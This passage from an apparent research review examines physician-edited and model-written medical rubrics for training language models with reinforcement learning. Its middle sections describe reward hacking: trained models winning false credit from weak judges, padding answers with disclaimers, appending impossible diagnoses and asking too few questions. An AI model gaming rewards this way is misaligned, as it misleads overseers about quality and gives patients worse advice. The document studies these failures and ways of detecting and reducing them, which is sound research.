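To cover more questions without editing every rubric, Lyu and colleagues derived general principles from the rubrics they had. They sorted the rubrics by urgency, by how much information was missing, by the user's expertise and by type of task, such as medication safety or interpreting a test. Within each category, a program grouped similar criteria and GPT-5.1 condensed roughly 60 at a time into one sentence, repeating this up to three times. Physicians edited the results into 119 principles. One principle for possible emergencies is to use calm wording, give next steps in order, and specify when and where to seek care.

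GPT-5.1 first chooses the categories for a new question. It then receives the matching principles, 22.9 on average, in a second prompt and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria for that question. Lyu and colleagues did this for 16,872 questions from the ChatDoctor and MedQuAD portions of UltraMedical's preference data. They did not need UltraMedical's answers or GPT-4 scores, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and the judge scores them against the new rubric.

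### What the edits changed

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on each kind of rubric and used the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table also includes two parts of LLMEval-Med, a test drawn from health records and expert-written scenarios.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench, all | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
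|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Written from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

Training on the edited rubrics raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 5.2 to 22.9 percent, while training on the unedited drafts raised it to 21.2 percent. Editing therefore accounts for 1.7 of the 17.7 points gained. It made more difference on the full HealthBench (4.1 points) and on reasoning (6.9 points).

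The score for safety and ethics was 3.6 points lower with edited rubrics than with drafts. Lyu and colleagues write that physician supervision makes safety-critical behaviour such as triage more consistent, but this result doesn't support that claim. They report one score per setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The comparison also doesn't measure everything the physicians contributed. GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' preferred answers when it drafted the rubrics, so the unedited rubrics also depended on their judgment. A run with drafts based on the original users' preferences would show how much the physicians' choices affected the results. The principles were distilled from edited rubrics, and without a set distilled from the unedited drafts for comparison, it is unclear whether their good results depend on the editing.

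Adding questions improved results on every measure in the table. With the larger set, a 30-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 15.0 to 33.4 percent. In a separate experiment with a fixed computing budget, the 4B model's score kept rising as the pool grew from 1,000 to 20,000 questions, with the largest gains by 5,000. Using more varied questions helped more than repeating the same ones, which favours an inexpensive way of writing rubrics.

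However, the main runs typically stopped improving within 20 training steps. If each step used 64 questions, the model had trained on at most 1,280 by then, less than a fifth of those with edited rubrics. This is hard to reconcile with steady gains up to 20,000 questions, and far fewer edited rubrics might have produced the same result.

### What $15,173 and $20,000 buy

ClinAlign used 632.2 hours of physicians' time, which cost $15,173, or $2.16 and 5.4 minutes per example. For each example, three physicians chose an answer and two reviewed the rubric in each round, with an average of 1.34 rounds. That makes about 5.7 tasks per example, or 57 seconds per task, which is surprisingly fast. Even if the hours cover only the rubric reviews, each review took about two minutes, during which a physician had to read a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria.

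The physicians who checked the ProMedical test set took about 30 minutes per item, and Geng and colleagues paid them $4 for each. At that pace and ClinAlign's wage of $24 an hour, one physician per example would have cost about $84,000, compared with ClinAlign's $15,173. The tasks differed, but the gap shows how much the cost depends on how long physicians spend reading. The $15,173 is the hours multiplied by the wage, so it excludes GPT-5.1's fees.

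Zhang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on UltraMedical, mainly on calls to GPT-4 Turbo. They got answers to nearly 60 times as many questions as ClinAlign's physicians handled, along with 1.8 million preference pairs. However, those pairs reflect GPT-4's preferences, while the money for ClinAlign went toward physicians' choices and the criteria behind them.

The two datasets complement each other, since ClinAlign's larger training set takes most of its questions from UltraMedical. The physicians' work cost an average of about 63 cents for each of the 23,906 questions, although they edited individual rubrics for only 29 percent of them.

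### ProMedical's safety veto

Geng and colleagues had physicians correct only samples of the rubrics. They filtered 823,703 public records, mostly from sources that UltraMedical also used, down to 51,990 questions. Three models answered the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics. In each cycle, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500 rubrics, and the corrected rubrics served as examples in Gemini's prompt. Experts eventually passed 96.4 percent of the rubrics they reviewed. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 1,870 rubrics still contain a fault.

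One expert correction involved a user who began a question about an 83-year-old aunt's liver cancer with "If you are a doctor". Gemini's rubric vetoed an answer for disclosing that it came from an AI. Training on that rubric would have rewarded the model for posing as a physician. The expert called the veto unreasonable, and the revised rubric penalises impersonation and rewards a professional tone under a separate criterion.

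ProMedical's score has three parts:

- S₁, proficiency, is the weighted sum of the core criteria an answer meets, with weights that add up to 1.
- S₂, excellence, is the number of bonus criteria it meets, such as showing empathy.
- S₃, safety, is the number of veto rules it breaks.

When two answers are compared, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency decides only if they tie on safety, and excellence only if they tie on both. For training, the three parts become one reward:

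r = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃, with λ ≥ 1 + β

The clip function keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β, where β leaves room for bonuses and α sets how much each bonus is worth. The penalty λ is at least as large as that upper limit, so a single violation brings the score to 0 or below. If β = 0.2, λ = 1.2, and a veto rule covers failing to send the feverish infant to hospital, answer B scores at most 0, however much other good advice it contains, while answer A keeps its 0.60.

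The veto matters because most core criteria in ProMedical have weights of only 0.02 to 0.05. Without it, missing the referral might lower an answer's score by 5 percent. When Geng and colleagues replaced the veto with an ordinary deduction, their reward model's safety accuracy fell from 90.3 to 82.7 percent. But in their main results they report a safety accuracy of 87.4 or 88.5 percent for the full model, so the true effect may be smaller. Removing the written criteria lowered the model's accuracy at choosing between answers from 88.5 to 83.2 percent, which supports using a checklist over a single score.

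A veto protects against a danger only if the rubric lists it and the judge detects it. GPT-4.1, which labelled the training answers against the rubrics, agreed with human experts 93.2 percent of the time.

### RubricHub's model-written criteria

RubricHub has about 110,000 questions with rubrics. About 30,000 of them (27.1 percent) are medical, and their rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. Li and colleagues used models for every step of writing the rubrics. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, draft criteria from the question and a reference answer, and a separate prompt merges the drafts. A model then compares two strong answers and adds stricter criteria to separate them. The stricter criteria are useful even when the easier ones are right, because the optimiser learns nothing from a training group in which every answer scores the same.

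In one medical record, a patient's foot turns red when it is on the floor, some weeks after ankle surgery and a cast. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining that gravity and changes in circulation after surgery are the most likely cause, and 10 for listing warning signs "such as severe pain, rapid swelling, calf tenderness". These priorities are sensible, but the judge's instructions don't require an answer to include every example after "such as". An answer that mentions only fever could get all 10 points for warning signs without mentioning calf tenderness, a possible sign of a blood clot.

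Training on the medical rubrics raised Qwen3-14B-Base's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2. Training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step raised it to 60.9, so the simplest version accounted for most of the gain, as in ClinAlign.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B model on selected GPT-5.1 answers and then trained it on RubricHub's rubrics. It scored 65.1 on HealthBench, compared with 52.9 for ClinAlign's best 4B model. This shows that a developer can get a high HealthBench score without physicians editing the training rubrics, but not that RubricHub's rubrics are better, because the starting models and the training also differed. The score may overstate the quality of such models' answers, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on RubricHub's medical questions with the additive formula raised rubric coverage while performance on separate physician-written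 criteria fell.

### Where physicians' time helps most

A clinician's rubric can also fail to express what the clinician meant. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to pick the best and worst of several AI-written notes on a patient visit and then write a rubric. A rubric passed only if a judge model using it scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. ClinAlign's developers could apply the same test, since each of their examples already has a preferred answer.

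In the same project, rubrics from OpenAI's o3 cost about a thousandth as much as the clinicians'. For later versions of the note-writing system, note rankings from o3's rubrics agreed with those from clinicians' rubrics (a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.46) about as closely as the clinicians' rankings agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43). For earlier versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed more closely with each other than with the model's. Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to better model rubrics and partly to the later notes, which had a median score of about 95 percent and so differed too little to rank easily.

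Their result also concerns an easier task than giving advice, because a model can check a note against the transcript of the visit, whereas a patient's question comes with no record of the right answer. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites RubricBench, a benchmark that showed a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. The paper's own method keeps criteria that several models agree on, which reduces the effect of one model's quirks but not of mistakes the models share.

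Expert time is the main obstacle to writing more rubrics by hand, and *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) also proposes reusable criteria as a solution. Reuse works best for advice that applies to many patients, such as telling them when to seek help, and less well for the facts that determine when that advice applies. A temperature of 38.5°C calls for emergency care at six weeks of age but usually not at six years, and a principle condensed from dozens of criteria may not preserve that distinction. If it doesn't, the model that writes the new rubric has to supply the distinction itself. The few minutes a physician has are probably better spent checking such thresholds than polishing criteria about tone, which models already draft well enough.

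## How models exploit medical reward scores

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because the optimiser strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score in the last batch of answers.

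A model can exploit a rubric-based reward in two ways. The judge model may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, such as a hospital referral that the answer only hints at. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric has no criterion for a serious fault, such as putting the referral after two pages of minor detail. A better judge reduces the first problem but not the second, because it still scores only what the rubric covers.

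### When the judge gives false credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with RubricHub's model-written rubrics. They ran the training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, keeping all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1 percent.

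Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

E = Σᵢ wᵢNᵢJᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢNᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, Nᵢ is 1 if the training judge newly credited it, and Jᵢ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and the whole panel rejects criteria that make up 26 of that weight, the rate is 65 percent.

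The exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent under GPT-4o-mini, so by the end the panel rejected nearly two-thirds of what the model seemed to be learning. Under gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent. It also rose by about 25 percentage points under GPT-4o-mini for versions of the student model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger student did not prevent the increase.

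The starting rate was 39 percent even though the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of criteria. The untrained model's answers met only about a quarter of the criteria, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10 percent of all criteria, so roughly a third of the criteria it credited were wrong before training began.

The model also scored higher on HealthBench when trained with the stronger judge. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, its score rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues write that it lost 25 percent of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19 percent. With gpt-oss-120b, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level. Even with the weak judge, the model finished well above its starting score, so false credit wasted only part of the training. Each judge was used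 in only one medical run at this model size, and chance could explain some of the late decline.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because a credit counts as valid if any one panel model approves it. But they compared the judges with medical experts' labels on about 3,200 criteria, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2, and the three panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9. The experts' labels therefore give little reason to trust the panel over gpt-oss-120b when they disagree, and some of the 15 to 21 percent may be justified credit. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, only about four points lower, yet the effect on training was large.

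### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits from their medical and science runs into three types. The examples below are medical.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Sends a feverish infant to hospital and advises against giving medicine first | Sends the infant to hospital but doesn't mention medicine |
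| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Asks where the patient lives | Notes that guidelines differ between regions |
| Accepting related content as a match | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | Says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy |

The example about where the patient lives comes from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). A patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The model neither asked where the patient lived nor gave a schedule, but the judge marked the location criterion as met. The infant example and the pregnancy answer are invented.

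GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, but the types of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Using gpt-oss-120b as a second opinion would therefore probably leave some false credits undetected.

Fan and Yoon tested how much credit depends on an answer's content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 percent. Deleting the relevant content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the relevant content in some answers, but that seems unlikely to explain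 such high rates.

One remedy gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 count as 0.1. The method also revises the rubric during training. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 8.8 to 10.6 with ordinary rubric training and to 13.0 with the full method. However, a different optimiser with an ordinary judge reached 13.3, and removing the evidence checks lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single run.

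A judge can also favour something unrelated to the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers that praised themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions with and without the bonus. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus and fell to 36.1 with it. A bonus for a particular layout had no such effect on the health questions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced that layout too rarely for training to reinforce it.

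### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and sample ten answers to each question. They then compute the average log-probability per token of those answers twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once with the question alone:

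Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question, rubric)]

A value of −0.4 means that, on average, removing the rubric makes each token about two-thirds as probable. The gap shrinks towards zero as the model learns to give the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. The answers written with the rubric are a good target by the panel's rubric scores, since even the untrained model scored 0.75 out of 1 when it could see the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't.

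In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the gap was smallest at step 250, when the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop there. In each of the four medical and science runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

The signal measures progress towards answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it misses flaws in the rubric itself. If the rubric encourages padding, the gap will keep closing as the model learns to pad. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the trained model's answers had serious faults that the rubric hardly measured.

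### When the rubric leaves out what matters

The reference panel preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged without them.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel's ratings rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness, from 5.91 to 4.82 for relevance and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

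Mahmoud and colleagues report that the rubrics give 90.2 percent of their weight to criteria for including something and only 8.6 percent to criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault. Adding text is therefore usually more likely to raise the model's score than lower it. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which the model met 25.6 percent of the time before training and 60.4 percent afterwards. Disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor fit almost any medical answer. On criteria for specific medical statements, which carry about half the weight, the rate rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 percent.

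The judges may have preferred the untrained model partly because their instructions, from Mahmoud and colleagues, told them to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared several trained models with their untrained starting point under these instructions and under a second set. One trained model won 20.7 percent of comparisons under the first set and 88.6 percent under the second. Ryu and colleagues did not test the model trained on ordinary rubric scores under the second set.

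### How a weighted sum rewards a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the formula that combines the criteria. The paper trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with the usual weighted sum, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is the score on the physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training and test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular user.

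Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When one test user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained 4-billion-parameter model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

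The weighted sum rewards each criterion in proportion to its weight, regardless of how hard it is to meet. In the earlier rubric for a feverish six-week-old, the referral is worth 10 points and requires the clinical knowledge to recognise when a fever is an emergency. Listing danger signs, explaining how to take a temperature and encouraging feeds are together worth another 10 points. This routine advice suits almost any question about a sick baby, so a model can learn to add it every time.

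The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by 1.1 points. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more relevant item gains about six points.

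### Counting criteria in groups

The paper's alternative is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids the fault in a negative one, and 0 otherwise. For group k, the group's score, its weight and the total reward are

s̃ₖ = ∏ qᵢ, w̃ₖ = Σ |wᵢ|, R̃ = Σₖ w̃ₖs̃ₖ / Σₖ w̃ₖ

where the product and the first sum cover the criteria in group k. A single failure makes the product zero.

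In the fever example, the weighted sum gave 0.60 both to answer A, which includes the referral, and to answer B, which omits it. One way to group the criteria is this:

| Group | Criteria | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refers the baby to an emergency department; doesn't suggest waiting at home | 20 | Passes | Fails |
| Care | Advises against medicine unless a clinician recommends it; lists danger signs; explains temperature-taking; encourages feeds | 13 | Fails | Passes |
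| Communication | Uses calm, plain language | 2 | Passes | Passes |

Answer B now scores (13 + 2) / 35 = 0.43, and answer A scores (20 + 2) / 35 = 0.63. Easy additions also stop raising the score. Adding a line about feeds would raise answer A from 0.60 to 0.72 under the weighted sum, but it would not change the score here because the care group would still be incomplete.

The result depends heavily on who defines the groups. Listing danger signs could just as reasonably be grouped with the decision. Answer A would then fail that group for omitting the list and score 2 / 35 = 0.06, while answer B, the dangerous one, would win with 11 / 35 = 0.31.

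ProRubric, the paper's full method, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to sort each checklist's items into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. It also adds a failure clause, which lists conditions under which an answer gets no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. An answer that sends the person straight to hospital gets no credit for the emergency group if it omits guidance about not eating or drinking. That group is worth only 59 of the rubric's 233 points, while the group on possible causes is worth 118.

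### A partial repair

The table shows results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
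| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost, and it has higher coverage. The groups may not be essential, since a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did equally well.

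These results support both explanations. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 points without rewording them. Adding one criterion that required the answer to be direct, stay in scope and suit the user recovered 8.2 points while keeping the weighted sum. ProRubric with the extra criterion recovered 17.1 points but remained 11 points below the untrained model. The extra criterion resembles what the physician criteria measure, so some of its benefit comes from training on something closer to the test.

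Cutting the weighted-sum answers by 42 percent barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test doesn't fully rule out length as a cause. But ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored almost 10 points higher.

The training data are not the cause either, because supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's selected answers raised appropriateness to 66.3. The fine-tuned model did at least as well as ProRubric on both appropriateness and HealthBench, where their scores were about level at 35.1 and 34.7. However, its MedQA accuracy fell from 65.2 to 59.5 percent, while ProRubric's stayed at 65.1 percent.

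The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned all these appropriateness scores by applying criteria that physicians wrote. The weighted sum also lowered the score under two other judges, but by less. The score fell by 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 under GPT-5.6-luna and 8 under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. In a blind comparison without rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna gave different verdicts on whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's.

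On HealthBench's physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. The physicians labelled other models' answers, and no clinician checked the long answers that this training produced.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues treat coverage as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, and add a measure of precision. Their reward, FORK, splits an answer into sentences and counts the share P that are both necessary and factually correct. It then combines P with coverage R:

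F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a 20-sentence answer covers 60 percent of the rubric by weight, and eight of its sentences are necessary and correct. Precision is 0.4 and F is 0.48. Deleting ten useless sentences raises precision to 0.8 and F to 0.69 without adding any medical content.

A judge matches sentences to the rubric's criteria to decide which are necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that match it, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. Repeating a point therefore earns no extra credit.

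The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical test questions, graded by GPT-5.4. The last column is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the untrained one when the grader did not see the rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (characters) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | n/a |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
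| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage, faults weighted more heavily | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK keeps most of the extra coverage in answers less than half as long. The two general criteria, for necessary and correct content, had almost no effect on the win rate. This seems to conflict with the ProRubric experiments, where the added criterion helped. But that criterion may have had more effect because it had as much weight as an average ProRubric group.

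FORK can still inherit gaps in the rubric. A sentence that matches no criterion earns no credit, so a vital warning that the rubric's writer forgot would count as unnecessary and lower the score. Necessity is also hard to judge, and the training judge's verdicts on it had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three frontier models.

### Rewards based on a final answer

Models can exploit medical rewards that don't use rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a pathology model for listing the correct diagnosis. The model learned to append rare diseases to every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. It also gave diagnoses so broad that the judge accepted them as matches for many diseases.

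Their reward formula favours short lists, but the penalty for one more guess is tiny. With their settings for a first consultation, a correct diagnosis at the top of a three-item list earns 0.73, and a fourth item lowers that only to 0.72. Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for answers that contradict the case. To catch vague answers, they also gave the judge related but wrong diagnoses from the original case report. A diagnosis that also matches most of these is too broad to be useful.

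Even a perfect checker doesn't prevent reward exploitation if it scores only the outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) trained a model to question simulated patients and then choose an action, which a program scored exactly. Each question slightly reduced the model's reward. Training often raised the average reward while teaching the model to ask too few questions and miss rare emergencies. In the diagnostic task, extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty gave better and steadier results. That test set had only two high-risk cases, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures would occur.

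### What a rubric score can hide

Some developers now adjust HealthBench scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where s is the original score, ℓ is the answer's length in characters and c sets the size of the penalty. On HealthBench-Hard, the developers deducted about 3.9 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added the same amount for every 500 below. KMed-31B scored 25.3 after adjustment, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.2. Their average answers were about 4,100 and 1,700 characters long, which implies original scores of roughly 42 and 39. The adjustment turned a small lead for KMed-31B into a deficit of 16 points.

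Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a smaller deduction for MeditronFO, 1.47 points per 500 characters. Medical training raised Apertus-70B's full HealthBench score by 10.0 points before this adjustment and 4.6 after it. On the Hard subset, the gain fell from 10.0 to 6.0, and it would disappear at the rate the KMed-31B developers used for that subset. Apertus learned by imitation rather than by optimising a rubric score, so this isn't reward hacking. It does show how much of a rubric gain can come with longer answers. Adjusted scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same deduction.

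The main evidence that datasets such as ClinAlign and RubricHub work is a higher HealthBench score after training on rubrics. Those gains may reflect better advice, but the 4B model trained on RubricHub's questions with a weighted sum also gained on HealthBench while the appropriateness of its answers fell by half. Adjusting for length wouldn't show whether the gains reflect better advice, since shortening that model's answers did little to restore their appropriateness.

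Physicians could test this more directly by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. Even at ten times ClinAlign's cost per example, 500 comparisons would cost about $11,000.

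## Checking the data and the labels

Physicians can detect a problem by comparing a model's answers before and after training, but finding the records that caused it requires checking the data directly. Clinicians can read a sample, judge models can screen a larger one, and a program can search for test questions that have leaked into the training set. These checks detect different errors, so a dataset can pass one and still have serious faults.

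### One clinician and 60 records

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had one clinician read 60 synthetic records from an earlier version of the MeditronFO corpus. The clinician rejected ten (16.7 percent). Ten records had an ambiguous question, six had a factual error, four had an unsafe recommendation and four had a hallucination (invented content stated as fact). A record could have more than one fault.

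Sixty records give only a rough estimate. A standard 95 percent interval (the Wilson interval) for a share p in a sample of n records is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With 10 rejections in 60 records, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 9 to 28 percent. A developer might patch a corpus with a rate near 9 percent and regenerate one with a rate near 28 percent, but 60 records are too few to distinguish between them.

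In response to the audit, the developers regenerated answers that had stopped partway through and began dropping questions whose gold label the teacher model never reached. Neither fix does much about ambiguity, the most common fault. If a question has two defensible options and the teacher's answers vary between them, at least one of its eight attempts will almost always match the label, so the question stays in the corpus.

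The audit came before these fixes, so 16.7 percent isn't the error rate of the final corpus. The sample also left out the public exam questions, which make up more than a third of the final records. The developers didn't ask the clinician to look for answers that contradicted their labels. An audit of this size is most useful for finding common faults that nobody expected, such as the unfinished answers.

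### What a random sample misses

Rare errors are much harder to find by reading. Suppose one record in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose. In a corpus of 533,888 records, that makes about 534 dangerous records. If a share q of the records is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If one record in 1,000 is bad (q = 0.001), a sample of 60 has a 94 percent chance of containing no bad records, and a sample of 200 has an 82 percent chance. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad one. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours and cost $6,000 at the $24 an hour that ClinAlign's physicians earned. Reviewers who found one bad dose among those 3,000 records might still take it for an isolated slip.

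Even if reviewers find no errors in n records, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, by the same 95 percent standard. A sample of 200 records with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1.5 percent, or about 8,000 bad records in a corpus of this size.

Choosing records by topic can help a great deal when errors cluster. Suppose all 534 dangerous records are among 2,000 about warfarin. A random sample of 200 from the whole corpus would still miss all of them 82 percent of the time, but a reviewer who checked ten random warfarin records would find at least one dangerous record about 96 percent of the time. Reviewers could do the same for other areas where a small mistake does great harm, such as insulin doses, drugs in pregnancy and fever in newborns. They would still need some random records from the whole corpus to find errors in topics they hadn't thought to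 check.

### Screening with judge models

Judge models can read far more records than clinicians can. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B check about 200 records from each of the four parts of the final MeditronFO corpus. The judges scored each record on five clinical criteria, including safety, and a record was flagged if any score was negative. After weighting each part by its size, the estimated share of flagged records in the corpus was 12.2 percent (about 65,000 records) for Gemini and 9.7 percent (about 52,000) for Gemma. The developers suggest filtering out such records in future work.

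A developer would want to know how well each judge's flags match a clinician's before using it as a filter. The two judges also checked the 60 records from the earlier audit, and the table shows how many of the clinician's findings each one caught.

| Fault | Clinician | Also found by Gemini | Also found by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
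| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Record rejected | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The judges flagged most of the rejected records but often missed the specific fault. They also flagged many records that the clinician had accepted (17 of 50 for Gemini and 11 for Gemma). If the developers had used Gemini's flags as a filter, they would have discarded almost two acceptable records for each bad one.

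That might be acceptable when a model can easily write more questions, but it could be harmful if the wrongly flagged records have something in common. For example, a judge that applies the standards of hospital care in rich countries might flag phenobarbital for epilepsy, and the filter would then remove the cases that MeditronFO's clinician panel tried to protect.

Gemini's flag rates aren't error rates. It flagged 34 percent of the audited records that the clinician had accepted, nearly three times its rate for the whole final corpus. The fixes probably explain part of the difference, and the public exam questions, which were only in the later sample, might also contribute. A second clinician audit, of records from the final corpus, would show how many of Gemini's flags in it are correct.

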